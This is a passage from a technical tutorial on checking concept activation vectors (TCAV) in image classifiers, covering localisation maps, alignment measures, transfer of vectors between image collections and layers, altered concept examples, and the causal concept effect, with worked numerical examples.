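A concept localisation map shows which parts of a picture contribute to the classifier's answer. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues calculate it at each position of the layer's grid:

contribution = b / (number of positions) + sum of (weight × activation) at that position

Here b is the classifier's constant, which they spread evenly over the grid so that the contributions add up to the classifier's total for the picture. They keep only the positive contributions, enlarge the map to the picture's size and overlay it.

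Suppose a grid has four positions, which show a car, a road, the sky and a wall. The weighted sums are 1.1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and the constant is −0.8. The constant is split equally, so each position gets −0.2 and the contributions are 0.9, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.1. They add up to 1.0, and the map highlights the car strongly and the road weakly.

The maps showed an error that had not been obvious with the other visual methods. The vector for "building" often responded to the upper corners of pictures. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that these corners, perhaps because they contain sky, help to identify outdoor scenes, where buildings are common. But a detector for sky should respond to all the sky in a picture, not to one corner. The researchers suggest that the network can encode position because it pads the edges of each picture, usually with zeros, which distinguishes the edges from the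 middle. Averaging the activations over the grid before fitting made the problem much less common.

The positions on a map are approximate because each position in a late layer depends on a large part of the picture. A map also cannot separate stripes from the shirt they are on.

Nicolson and colleagues' spatial norms show whether a concept vector favors certain positions in the image, without using any pictures. The analyst splits the vector into one piece per grid position and calculates the length of each piece. If the striped examples show stripes only on the right, the pieces on the right are longer. Nicolson and colleagues used these lengths to discover that their "dark borders" vector mainly represented borders at the top. The lengths don't show what the vector responds to at the positions it favors.

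### Measures of alignment

Inspection depends on the person who looks at the pictures. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three measures to reduce this dependence.

Hard accuracy is accuracy on pictures with replaced backgrounds, the test from the previous section. A "horse" vector that relies on pasture should do badly on a horse against a kitchen background. The measure can detect reliance on the background but not reliance on anything inside the concept's outline.

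The segmentation score is the share of the map's positive contributions that fall inside the outline. In the four-position example, it is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75.

Augmentation robustness measures how little a vector responds to changes that leave the concept in place, such as flipping the picture, removing its colour, adding noise or replacing the background. If such a change shifts the activation by Δz, then

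robustness = 1 − average of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖

The fraction is the absolute value of the cosine between the vector and the shift. A score of 1 means all the shifts are at right angles to the vector.

The table gives averages for vectors fitted with 50 concept examples. In each pair, the first number is for the full grid and the second is for activations averaged over the grid. The joint vector is fitted for correct classification and agreement with the outlines at the same time.

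| Type of vector | Accuracy (%) | Hard accuracy (%) | Segmentation score | Robustness to new backgrounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier | 82.9 / 84.8 | 55.1 / 57.1 | 0.161 / 0.186 | 0.938 / 0.957 |
| Mean difference | 80.4 / 82.3 | 53.5 / 53.9 | 0.143 / 0.155 | 0.908 / 0.913 |
| Outline-based | 63.3 / 72.8 | 59.0 / 60.7 | 0.231 / 0.225 | 0.990 / 0.993 |
| Average of classifier and outline-based | 83.1 / 84.8 | 57.1 / 58.6 | 0.193 / 0.205 | 0.957 / 0.968 |
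| Joint | 81.5 / 82.1 | 54.4 / 54.7 | 0.147 / 0.152 | 0.961 / 0.956 |

For the full grid, the mean difference does worst on all three alignment measures. For averaged activations, it does worst on two, but the joint vector scores slightly lower on the third, segmentation. This mostly fits the earlier calculation, in which the mean difference absorbed whatever was more common among the concept examples. The outline-based vectors do best, but their fitting procedure optimises what the segmentation score measures. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues similarly warn that augmentation stops being a useful test once the analyst has also used it for fitting.

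The segmentation scores are hard to interpret without knowing how much of the picture the concept fills. If a concept filled 16% of the average picture, contributions scattered at random would score about 0.16. The comparison between types is still fair because they all use the same pictures, but an analyst judging a single vector should also calculate that share.

A baseline is even more important for robustness. In a space with 100,352 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given shift. The cosine between them averages about 0.0025 in absolute value, so a meaningless vector would have a robustness of about 0.997, higher than any of the full-grid vectors in the table. High robustness is therefore desirable only if the vector also detects the concept.

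### Results that an analyst can predict

If a vector represents dogs, it should affect dog classes more than others. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested this on ResNet50, whose 1,000 ImageNet classes include, by their count, 117 dog breeds. For each class, they calculated the share of dog pictures for which a small step along the "dog" vector raised that class's output. An ordinary TCAV score would use pictures of each class instead of dog pictures.

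The share was about 70% for dog breeds and close to 50% for most other classes. Every type of vector showed this pattern, which is good evidence that the vectors were related to dogs.

The figure could not have been 100% for every breed, so 70% is not as low as it may seem. The outputs in this test are probabilities that add up to 1, so a step can't raise them all. In a clear photograph of a dog, the breeds already have most of the probability, so any increase for one breed comes largely from the others.

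However, the comparison with unrelated classes is a weak test, because a vector for "furry animal" would also favour spaniels over lorries. Comparisons with cats and wolves are more informative, because these classes share features that are likely to occur with dogs. Some related classes, including the primates, showed peaks, which were smaller when the researchers averaged the activations over the grid.

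Several late layers showed no clear peak for dogs, and using 500 examples instead of 50 barely helped. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute this to poor alignment, since late layers usually separate concepts well. An analyst who picks the layer with the highest accuracy could therefore get a worse vector.

#### Opposed concepts

Concepts with opposite meanings should have vectors that point in roughly opposite directions. Nicolson and colleagues' vectors for regular and irregular vascular structures failed this check, with a cosine of 0.11.

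The result depends on the negatives as well as the network. In the earlier model, s is the shift from any vascular structure, r is the further shift from regular ones, and s is about 12% longer than r. None of the negatives there had vascular structures. Suppose that 20% of them now show regular structures and another 20% show irregular ones. The two vectors become

regular = 0.6s + r

irregular = 0.6s − r

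The two vectors have a cosine of −0.38, although the network hasn't changed. A failed check therefore means that the vectors don't isolate regularity, not that the layer fails to encode it. Passing the check doesn't guarantee that they isolate it, either. If one clinic had supplied most of the regular cases and another most of the irregular ones, the vectors could point in opposite directions because the clinics used different cameras.

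### Networks with a known target

A more demanding check is to train a network to detect one concept and see whether TCAV finds it. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, did this for signs that doctors look for in skin lesions. Another network supplied the labels for each sign. TCAV passed if, in at least six of eight settings, the concept the network was trained to detect had the highest average score and that score differed significantly from that of random vectors.

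One of their networks shows how a confounder can go undetected. They built its training groups from the quartiles of the predicted label for "blue-whitish veil", but hardly any pictures had a veil, with only 41 of 33,126 reaching a predicted value of 0.5. The groups differed by 0.33 standard deviations in the veil label and by 1.22 in the label for vascular structures, so the network could learn to detect blood vessels instead. TCAV still identified the veil as the target. Rahman and colleagues call this success circular because TCAV's concept examples came from the same labels and were therefore confounded in the same way.

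They then built fairer training sets by pairing pictures that differed in the target label but were similar in the other six. They trained 16 networks on these sets, four for each of four concepts, and TCAV found the target in 11. It failed on one ResNet-50 and on all four vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. A method that changes the pictures themselves found the target in all 16.

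TCAV also gave inconsistent results for networks that should behave alike. When the researchers retrained the same type of network from a different random start, the rank correlation between the two sets of TCAV concept scores averaged only 0.32. The correlation was 0.88 for the method that changes the pictures, so the networks themselves were probably similar.

Finally, they trained a network on shuffled melanoma labels, so it had no real pattern to learn. Its largest TCAV effect was still 0.83 times the typical value for the networks trained on the real labels. The TCAV score depends only on signs, so it does not reflect how little the shuffled-label network's output varied. The standard deviation of that output was 0.12, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the networks trained on the real labels.

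This comparison used only one shuffled network. The problem also affects the method compared with TCAV, whose ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.47 after the researchers adjusted for the scale of the outputs. An analyst can still use a similar control. If "striped" gets the same score in a shuffled-label network as in her real one, the score is no evidence that her network learned anything about stripes.

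Trying the procedure on a control network with a known target tests all of it, including the choice of layer and of positive and negative examples. A procedure that works there may still fail on the network being explained, which may encode the concept differently.

### Expert review

In Kim and colleagues' study of diabetic eye disease, the concept scores for the most severe grade were high for signs that doctors associate with it and low for an irrelevant sign. The aneurysm score for the mild grade (grade 1) was unexpectedly high, which the researchers linked to the network often grading mild cases as moderate (grade 2).

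The errors are useful evidence because they don't depend on the concept vector. But the connection is looser than it first appears. A high score for grade 1 means that a step towards aneurysms raises the grade 1 logit, which by itself would make the network choose grade 1 more often. To explain why it chooses grade 2, the analyst needs the effect on the difference between the two logits:

[∇h₂(f(x)) − ∇h₁(f(x))] · v

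If this is positive for mild cases, a step towards aneurysms pushes the network towards the higher grade.

The vector could also represent disease in general, since eyes with aneurysms probably have other damage. Moving a mild case away from "healthy" could then raise the grade 1 logit even if the network didn't respond specifically to aneurysms. A doctor who recognises that a score conflicts with medical practice can't tell from the score alone whether the problem is in the network or the vector.

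Agreement with an expert is even harder to interpret, since Nicolson and colleagues got medically sensible scores from melanoma vectors that they didn't trust.

### When the result looks plausible

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes. They point out that when an algorithm discovers a direction without labels, researchers examine it closely to work out what it means. Researchers rarely examine a vector already labeled "striped" as closely.

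People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have interpreted a picture correctly. Kim and colleagues showed 50 people saliency maps for networks trained on captioned photographs and asked how important the image and the caption were to each network. People identified the more important one only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were roughly as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

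An analyst can reduce the bias by hiding the label. She could give a colleague the sorted or generated pictures for the "striped" vector, a clothing vector and a random vector, with the three sets in mixed order, and ask for a name for each set. If the colleague calls the "striped" set "shirts", the vector may be picking out shirts, which the analyst might have overlooked.

She can also write down in advance which results would count as failure. Rahman and colleagues put their pass rules into code before each test. The method that changes the pictures failed the first rule because it did not identify the veil as the veil network's target, although TCAV had given the expected answer for the same network. Rahman's team looked for the reason and found that the training groups differed mainly in blood vessels and pigment network.

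## Whether a vector learned on one set of images holds on another

The fourth premise is that a concept vector represents the same concept in the images being explained as in the concept examples. An analyst may learn a vector for "striped" from close-ups of fabric, then use it to calculate sensitivities for photographs of zebras.

A concept vector transfers to a new set of images if it separates the images that contain the concept from those that don't, and if testing a class with it gives the same result as testing with a vector learned from the new images. The first condition doesn't guarantee the second, because a vector can detect a concept well without pointing in the direction that the concept moves activations.

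### How a concept's direction can change

Suppose a layer has two numbers, s for stripes and g for fur, and each is 0 or 1. Adding stripes to any picture raises s by 1 and leaves g alone, so stripes have the same direction, (1, 0), in every picture. The next layer calculates two new numbers:

r₁ = max(0, s + g − 1)

r₂ = max(0, s − g)

Many image networks are built from steps like these, which take a weighted sum and replace negative results with zero.

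| Picture | Earlier layer (s, g) | Next layer (r₁, r₂) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain shirt | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Striped shirt | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Plain horse | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Zebra | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

In the next layer, stripes shift a shirt's activation by (0, 1) and an animal's by (1, 0), so the two shifts are perpendicular. If the zebra logit equals r₁, its sensitivity to a vector learned from shirts is 0 at every zebra, so the TCAV score is 0. At the earlier layer, the same shirts give the vector (1, 0) and a score of 1.

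The later vector separates striped shirts from plain ones perfectly, so testing it on held-out shirts would not reveal the problem. On animals it would do no better than chance, because r₂ is 0 for both horses and zebras. A third layer could add r₁ and r₂ to recover s, and stripes would again have a single direction. So an analyst can't assume that transfer steadily improves or worsens with depth.

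### One network, two collections of pictures

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much the source of the examples matters. They used a ResNet18 network trained to recognise the 365 scene classes of Places365, a photograph collection. They made concept vectors for it from two other collections with labels for objects and parts, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). To get the vectors, they fitted linear classifiers to the last layer before the output for 32 concepts that appear in at least 1% of the pictures.

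The classifiers worked well on their own collections, with an average AUROC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.087 across the 32 published values. (The reported average of 0.078 is their median.) The table shows six of the concepts.

| Concept | AUROC, ADE20k | AUROC, Pascal | Cosine between the two vectors |
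| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ceiling | 0.966 | 0.930 | 0.267 |
| Person | 0.922 | 0.921 | 0.253 |
| Sky | 0.989 | 0.798 | 0.104 |
| Chair | 0.905 | 0.896 | 0.034 |
| Plate | 0.906 | 0.948 | −0.009 |
| Rock | 0.926 | 0.828 | −0.024 |

These cosines are low, but the vectors are not completely unrelated. This layer has 512 numbers, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.044. Fourteen of the 32 cosines are more than two standard deviations above zero, while we would expect about one if the directions were random.

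#### How much is sampling noise?

Some of the difference would appear even if both sets of examples came from the same collection. A concept present in 1% of Pascal has only about 60 positive pictures in the 60% of the collection that Ramaswamy and colleagues used for fitting. Suppose that activations scatter with a variance of 1 in every direction, that the concept shifts them by u, and that negatives are plentiful. Two mean-difference vectors, each made from its own n concept examples, then have

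cosine ≈ ‖u‖² / (‖u‖² + 512/n)

With n = 60 and ‖u‖² = 7.2, each vector has an AUROC of about 0.90, but the cosine between them is only 0.46. So noise could explain a large part of the gap for the rarest concepts, though probably not a cosine near zero. A classifier's normal can vary more than a mean difference, which makes the simple model too optimistic. The obvious control, which Ramaswamy and colleagues don't run, is to fit vectors to two separate halves of ADE20k and report their cosine.

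#### Frequencies and scenes

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cosines are low because the collections differ in content. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20k's, though "dog" isn't one of the 32 concepts. "Chair" is one of them, and its cosine is only 0.034 even though its frequencies are similar in Pascal (13.5%) and ADE20k (16.7%).

How often a concept appears matters less than what else is in the pictures. Its frequency isn't in the formula for the mean difference, u + (p − q)w, because the analyst averages the concept examples and the negatives separately. The shares p and q of a companion such as clothing do depend on the collection. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little else of the room, while ADE20k's show whole bedrooms. A "curtain" vector from ADE20k could therefore include a component for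 other furniture that a Pascal vector would lack.

#### The same neuron with two names

They also used Bau and colleagues' method to name individual neurons in the same layer. Of the 123 neurons that counted as detectors with both collections, 60 received very different names according to the main text, and 69 according to the appendix. One neuron was named a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

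A neuron might respond to both things. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this and found that only 7 of the 69 neurons passed the method's threshold of 0.04 for both names. But rare concepts can hardly pass it, because the method uses the 0.5% of places where the neuron is most active. If horses filled 0.01% of ADE20k's total area, even a neuron that responded to every horse would score at most 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. So a neuron's name can change with the image collection even if the neuron responds to the same things in both.

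The third comparison used lists of the objects in each picture to predict the network's answers directly. For "corn field", the most important objects were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20k, and tyre, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal. Someone who saw only the Pascal list might conclude that the network detects dogs to identify corn fields.

### Whether nearly perpendicular vectors can agree

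A low cosine between the two vectors doesn't mean that they would lead to different TCAV scores. Suppose a concept shifts activations by (1, 1) in both collections, so its true direction is the same. Across the pictures in collection A, the first activation has a variance of 0.3 and the second has a variance of 3. In collection B, the variances are swapped.

Linear discriminant analysis divides each coordinate of the mean difference by that coordinate's variance. Scaled to length one, the vectors are about (0.995, 0.100) for A and (0.100, 0.995) for B. Their cosine is 0.20, although the concept has the same effect in both collections. Here are the sensitivities for two classes with different gradients.

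| Gradient of the class logit | Vector from A | Vector from B | Mean difference from either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.41 |
| (1, −0.5) | 0.95 | −0.40 | 0.35 |

The vectors from A and B agree for the first class. For the second class, the vector from B has the wrong sign, so the class would score 1 with A's examples and 0 with B's.

How often two vectors agree depends on the gradients. If the gradients of different classes pointed in random directions, the vectors would agree on the sign for a share of classes equal to

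1 − (angle between the vectors) / 180°

If gradients pointed in random directions, two vectors with a cosine of 0.087, or an angle of 85 degrees, would agree on whether a logit rises or falls 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A cosine of 0.85, typical of a classifier's normal and a mean difference from the same images, would give 82%. But real gradients aren't random. Training has adjusted the "bathroom" logit to rise with whatever indicates a bathroom, so two different "sink" vectors may both raise it.

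Ramaswamy and colleagues compare the vectors but not the TCAV scores, so their result shows that the choice of image collection changes the vector a great deal, but not how often it changes the score. Comparing the scores would be easy. Only a linear step follows the layer they used, so each vector scores exactly 0 or 1 for a class, depending on the sign of the directional derivative. With 32 concepts and 365 classes, they would need to compare the signs for 11,680 pairs.

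In this example the mean difference transfers perfectly because it doesn't depend on how the points scatter. *ConEx* gives a related reason for using mean differences, citing Martin and Weller (2019) as evidence that they are more robust to perturbation than classifier-based vectors. But mean differences also include the full effect of any companion, so they transfer badly when the collections contain different companions.

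### Fitting on one collection and testing on the other

The more direct test of transfer has three steps:

1. Fit a vector to ADE20k and test it on held-out pictures from ADE20k and from Pascal.
2. Do the same with a vector fitted to Pascal.
3. Calculate both vectors' TCAV scores for the same photographs of the same classes.

In the example above, each vector has an AUROC of 0.91 on its own collection and 0.67 on the other. A drop like this is a sign that the vector depends on the collection, but the analyst can't tell from it which direction is right. She should compare each result with that of a vector fitted to the collection she is testing on, because some collections are harder than others for any vector.

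If both vectors separate the concept on both collections of images and give the same scores, a low cosine between them doesn't matter. If they separate it on both but give different scores, the conclusion depends on which vector is used, so neither score is reliable. A vector that fails on the other collection probably depends on things that often appear alongside the concept, or covers only one form of it.

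Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues partly tested whether a vector learned on one set of images holds on another by replacing only the backgrounds. The large drop in accuracy is the clearest evidence so far that ordinary classifiers transfer poorly, although the edited pictures were unnatural. A test across image collections would use natural pictures, but it would change the backgrounds, styles and objects all at once.

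### Whether to match the training data

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise analysts to choose concept examples from a distribution similar to the network's training data. They also conclude that an explanation applies only to images from the same distribution as the examples. Kim and colleagues describe the freedom to use new examples as the key benefit of their method, because it lets even non-experts define a concept and refine it while testing a hypothesis.

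To measure how closely each collection resembled the training data, Ramaswamy and colleagues removed the scene network's final linear layer and refitted it on each collection to reproduce the network's original answers. The refitted network matched those answers 75.7% of the time on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. In a similar test on pictures much like its training data, a bird classifier matched its original answers 89.3% of the time.

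ADE20k is therefore probably closer to the scene network's training data, but the number of pictures also affects these figures. If the researchers fitted on 60% of each collection, as in their main comparison, ADE20k supplied about 32 pictures per scene class and Pascal about 17. Fitting on an equally small sample of the original training photographs would show how much of the shortfall comes from the small number of pictures.

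The advice is sensible, but the experiment shows only that two collections produce different vectors. It doesn't test whether the collection closer to the training data produces the better vector. Testing that would require a network for which the researchers already knew each concept's true direction.

Matching also preserves correlations in the training photographs that the analyst may want to remove. If most striped things in them are animals on grass, a matched set of examples will mix stripes with grass. A texture collection breaks that link but introduces differences in framing and sharpness, especially if the negatives come from elsewhere. In the set-up that Wenkmann and Garreau analyse, for instance, the random negatives come from the training set, but the concept examples need not.

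The vector most needs to hold on images of the class being explained, because the analyst calculates the gradients there. In the example with shirts and zebras, she could use tigers as the concept examples and lions as the negatives. Tigers have stripes and fur, so the later layer would give the vector (1, 0), which is right for zebras. The concept examples don't have to come from the training set and shouldn't include zebras, but they need to show stripes on the kind of thing she is asking about. The negatives should come from the same source.

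Kim and colleagues' method lets an analyst choose the images that define a concept, so she can easily repeat a test with different collections. She can make one "striped" vector from textures, another from clothes and a third from animals, and report all three scores for zebras. If the scores agree, her conclusion doesn't depend on one collection. If only the animal vector scores high, she has learned something more specific than "stripes matter".

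### Stripes on the left and stripes on the right

Two sets of examples can also differ in where the concept appears. In a layer whose output is a grid, stripes on the left and stripes on the right affect different numbers in the activation. If the activation had one number for each side, the two concept vectors would be (1, 0) and (0, 1). These are perpendicular, but a class that depends on stripes anywhere, with the gradient (1, 1), would have a sensitivity of 1 to both.

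Vectors learned from images that show a concept in different positions get different TCAV scores when the class depends on position. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on synthetic pictures of shapes, with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For that class, the vector for stripes on the left had high TCAV scores. The vector for stripes on the right often scored no better than random vectors, although its examples showed the same stripes. They also fine-tuned a vision transformer on these pictures, and its scores varied with position too, but much less.

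To get a similar contrast with real pictures, the researchers tested ImageNet networks using concept examples with either the edges or the middle greyed out. For the class "anemone fish", at least one concept appeared to have a positive effect in one version and a negative effect in the other. This shows that a concept's position in the example images can reverse its apparent effect. Because the grey areas are unnatural, it doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary photographs.

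An analyst can get a position-dependent vector by accident. Even when the striped examples favoured no position, each "striped" vector had larger weights in some parts of the grid than in others. The pattern changed with every new set of random negatives and disappeared in the average over many vectors, which is another reason to make several.

Textures that fill the frame cause a further mismatch. A zebra photograph may show the animal in the middle with grass around it, but a vector learned from striped textures has weights at every position. A step along that vector adds stripes to the grass as well as the zebra, and the sensitivity includes both effects. Averaging the activations over the grid before fitting stops the classifier from favouring certain positions, but the resulting vector still adds stripes everywhere.

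An analyst who suspects that position matters can test "striped left" and "striped right" as separate concepts. A large difference between their scores is evidence that the network responds to stripes differently on each side.

### From one layer to the next

The pictures in the first example gave a score of 1 at one layer and 0 at the next, so transfer can fail when only the layer changes. Nicolson and colleagues tested how closely the vectors at two layers correspond. They added the "striped" vector to an activation at an earlier layer of a ResNet-50 and ran the network forward to a later layer. They then compared the result with the later layer's activation after adding that layer's own "striped" vector directly.

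The two results differed, but by less than when a vector made from random pictures replaced the later vector. Even a vector optimised to reduce the difference couldn't remove it. So the "striped" vectors at the two layers are related but don't have the same effect on the network.

The same step at one layer can have different effects at a later layer for different pictures. For example, if the calculation between the two layers is max(0, a), raising a by 1 raises the result by 1 for a picture with a = 2 but changes nothing for a picture with a = −3, so no fixed step at the later layer can match both.

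Nicolson and colleagues suggest that different layers represent different versions of a concept. When they generated pictures to match the "car" vectors, the early layers produced box-like shapes and the later ones produced recognisable sections of cars. A vector learned on photographs of cars may therefore transfer more easily to photographs of lorries at an early layer, where it represents little more than boxes, but it is also less specific to cars at that layer.

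Despite these differences, results across layers were evenly split on the direction of a concept's effect in only 5.5% of cases for the synthetic pictures and 2.1% for ImageNet. If the analyst's score for "striped" changes sign between layers, she can check whether each layer's vector still detects stripes in pictures of animals, and give less weight to the layers where it doesn't.

### Concept examples with invisible changes

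Brown and Kvinge (2022) showed in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* that a concept vector can change drastically even when the example images look almost the same to a person. They altered pixel values in the examples by at most 8 on a scale of 255, or about 3%, so that the network's activations for these images moved towards those for unrelated pictures.

The experiment measured how sensitive GoogLeNet's "zebra" class is to stripes, using 40 striped pictures from a texture collection and 70 sets of negative examples. The table shows the average sensitivity, not the share of sensitivities that are positive. The last row gives the range across attacks aimed at different layers.

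| Concept examples | Layer 3a | Layer 3b | Layer 4a | Layer 4b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| With random noise | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Deliberately altered | 0.17–0.37 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.19–0.35 | 0.18–0.44 |

The averages stayed positive, so these figures don't show that the ordinary TCAV score would have fallen, but they do matter for comparisons between concepts. Using relative concept vectors, Brown and Kvinge found that stripes were more important than dots for zebras before the attack and far less important after it.

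Altering a concept's pictures could also make an irrelevant concept look important. Changing corgi pictures so that their activations moved towards those of honeycomb textures raised the score of "corgi" for the class "honeycomb" at every layer. Alterations designed for GoogLeNet also worked on two networks with different architectures, including a vision transformer.

Activation maximisation, which generates pictures to match a vector, didn't expose the attack. The pictures for the altered vectors still looked like stripes or scales, apart from odd colours, so an analyst who relied on this method could accept a vector that gives very different scores from the original.

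Brown and Kvinge infer from the noise results that concept-based methods are also vulnerable to natural differences between the concept examples and the training images. The results support this only weakly, since noise made a large difference at one layer and almost none at two others. Nobody chooses the differences between two ordinary collections to mislead the network, whereas a deliberate attack searches for the worst small change. Still, the attack shows that pictures that look right to a person can produce the wrong vector, so an analyst who downloads a ready-made set of examples has reason to compare its scores with those from pictures she collected herself.

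### Generated pictures and written descriptions

Collecting example pictures takes time, and researchers have begun to use generated ones instead. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) evaluates pictures generated from a written prompt alone. It examines how similarly the network represents generated and real pictures, and whether both have the same influence on the resulting explanations. It also describes related work in which researchers use a few real pictures to refine the generated ones.

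Both comparisons are necessary because each tests one part of transfer. If generated and real stripes had similar vectors but different TCAV scores, the generated pictures would not be a safe substitute for real ones. The cosine similarity also needs a baseline from two sets of real pictures, as explained for ADE20k and Pascal.

The choice of negatives matters at least as much as the choice of generator. If all the striped pictures are generated and all the negatives are photographs, the share of generated images is p = 1 among the positives and q = 0 among the negatives, so the mean difference includes the whole shift caused by the generator's style. Generating the negatives with the same model makes the two shares equal and removes that shift. The analyst can also request matched pairs, such as the same sofa with and without stripes, which are hard to find among photographs. She still has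 to check that the generator hasn't changed anything else, such as the lighting.

Written descriptions can replace the pictures. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* describes one such method, Text2Concept. It uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to turn a description such as "striped" into a list of numbers. A trained linear layer then maps these numbers to those of the network under study, and the result serves as the concept vector.

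This saves the analyst from choosing pictures, but it adds two places where transfer can fail. CLIP may itself associate "striped" with shirts, if its captions mostly used the word for clothes. The linear layer may also miss a feature that only one of the two networks encodes. (Vectors learned from written prompts inside language models raise their own questions about transfer, which a later section covers.)

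If an analyst has real pictures of a concept, she can use them to check a vector learned from generated pictures or text. She tests whether the vector detects the concept in the real pictures and gives the same scores as a vector learned from them. But she is most likely to use generated pictures or text for concepts that are hard to photograph, where she can't make that comparison. Success with "striped" and "dotted" is therefore only indirect evidence that the method works for, say, a rare sign of eye disease, which the generator or CLIP may never have learned to represent correctly.

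## Whether the network uses the concept

Suppose an analyst has a vector for "striped" that does not encode clothing and detects stripes on animals as well as on fabric. She still needs the fifth premise, that sensitivity along the vector shows that the network uses stripes to recognise zebras. "Uses" can mean different things, and each meaning requires its own measurement.

| Question | Measurement | What the analyst changes |
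| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the layer encode stripes? | held-out accuracy | nothing |
| Does the zebra logit change along the vector? | conceptual sensitivity | the activation |
| Does the output change when the stripes in the picture change? | causal concept effect | the picture |

A layer can encode stripes even if the rest of the network doesn't use them. Suppose a layer has one number for stripes and one for hooves, and the network only has to tell zebras from fish. The zebra logit could be ten times the hooves number. A linear classifier would detect stripes perfectly from the layer, but the logit's sensitivity along the stripes direction, (1, 0), would be zero for every zebra.

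The relation between the other two questions is less obvious. Let x be a photograph and x′ the same photograph with stripes added. The edit changes the zebra logit by

h(f(x′)) − h(f(x)) ≈ ∇h(f(x)) · [f(x′) − f(x)]

Conceptual sensitivity has the same form, with the concept vector v in place of the bracket. So the two have the same sign if the edit moves the activation along v and the logit changes at a steady rate along the way. The first condition fails if the vector contains clothing, and the second fails in the earlier example, where the logit stops rising once a picture has enough stripes.

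### Photographs with captions

Kim and colleagues used their captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers to test TCAV on networks for which they could estimate the right answer. In one dataset, every picture of a cab had the word "cab" at the bottom. In a noisier one, each picture might have a 30% chance of getting a random word, such as "rabbit", instead of the correct one. They trained four networks, each on a dataset with a different amount of caption noise. Each network could learn to rely on the photograph, the caption or both.

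They then removed the captions and measured accuracy again. A network that relied on the photograph should still do well, and one that relied on the caption should do badly.

For cabs, all four networks did well without captions, and the photograph's TCAV score was high and above the caption's. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the photograph's TCAV score rose with caption noise, as one would expect, since learning what a cucumber looks like helps the network more when captions are less reliable.

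The caption examples, with their shuffled surroundings, were very unlike the training pictures, but the caption vector's scores still agreed with the accuracy test. This is the paper's best evidence that concept examples can come from far outside the training distribution, although every network had trained on the captions themselves.

The accuracy test only approximates how much a network uses the captions. Suppose a cab photograph adds 5 to the cab logit, the word "cab" adds another 5, and the network answers "cab" whenever the logit is above 4. Removing the caption doesn't change the accuracy, although the caption affects the logit as much as the photograph does. Writing "cucumber" under photographs of cabs would better test whether the captions matter. The networks had also trained only on captioned pictures, so some of the errors on cucumbers may occur because pictures without captions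 were unfamiliar. The published comparison covers only two classes and four networks.

### Coloured bars

Goyal, Feder, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, found a case where TCAV is misleading. Each picture contains one red or green bar, and the network classifies the bar as horizontal or vertical. The researchers could change a bar's colour without changing anything else, so they could measure the effect of colour exactly.

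In one experiment, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour and gave the same answer when a bar was repainted. The TCAV score for colour was still 1.0.

Their alternative is the causal concept effect, the average change in the output when only the concept changes:

causal concept effect = E[y | do(C = 1)] − E[y | do(C = 0)]

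Here y is the network's output for the class, E is an average over pictures, and C is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't. The do-operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality, and do(C = 1) means giving every picture the concept and changing nothing else. An ordinary average for C = 1 includes only the pictures that already had the concept.

Suppose there are 500 horizontal and 500 vertical bars, and the network outputs 1 for every horizontal bar and 0 for every vertical one. Half of the bars are red and half are green, and 450 of the red bars are horizontal. The average output is therefore 0.9 for red bars and 0.1 for green bars, a difference of 0.8, although colour has no effect on the network's output. If the analyst paints all 1,000 bars red, half of them are still horizontal, so the average is 0.5. Painting them all green also gives 0.5, so the causal concept effect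 is 0.

#### How the score could be 1.0

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the correlation between colour and class made TCAV's result misleading. This could happen if the analyst takes her red and green concept examples from the biased pictures, where 90% of the red bars and 10% of the green ones are horizontal. The mean difference is then u + 0.8w, where u is the shift that red causes and w is the shift that a horizontal bar causes. If the layer has discarded colour, u is zero, so the "red" vector is a vector for "horizontal" and the score for the horizontal class would be 1.

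In that case the third premise, that the contrast is clean, is false. The analyst can avoid this problem by using equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars in both groups.

Balanced examples might not be enough, because the TCAV score doesn't measure the size of the sensitivities. Suppose red adds 1 to the logit for "horizontal", which is already 9 for a clearly horizontal bar. In a two-class network this raises the probability from about 0.9999 to 0.99995. The causal concept effect, measured on probabilities, is 0.00 to two decimal places, but every sensitivity is positive, so the TCAV score is 1. Both numbers are correct, but the effect on the probability depends on the starting logit. If the bar were so blurred that the logit was 0, the same shift would raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.73. Colour can therefore appear to have no effect on the network's output for clear pictures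 even if it has a large effect for ambiguous ones.

### Pasted objects, digits and faces

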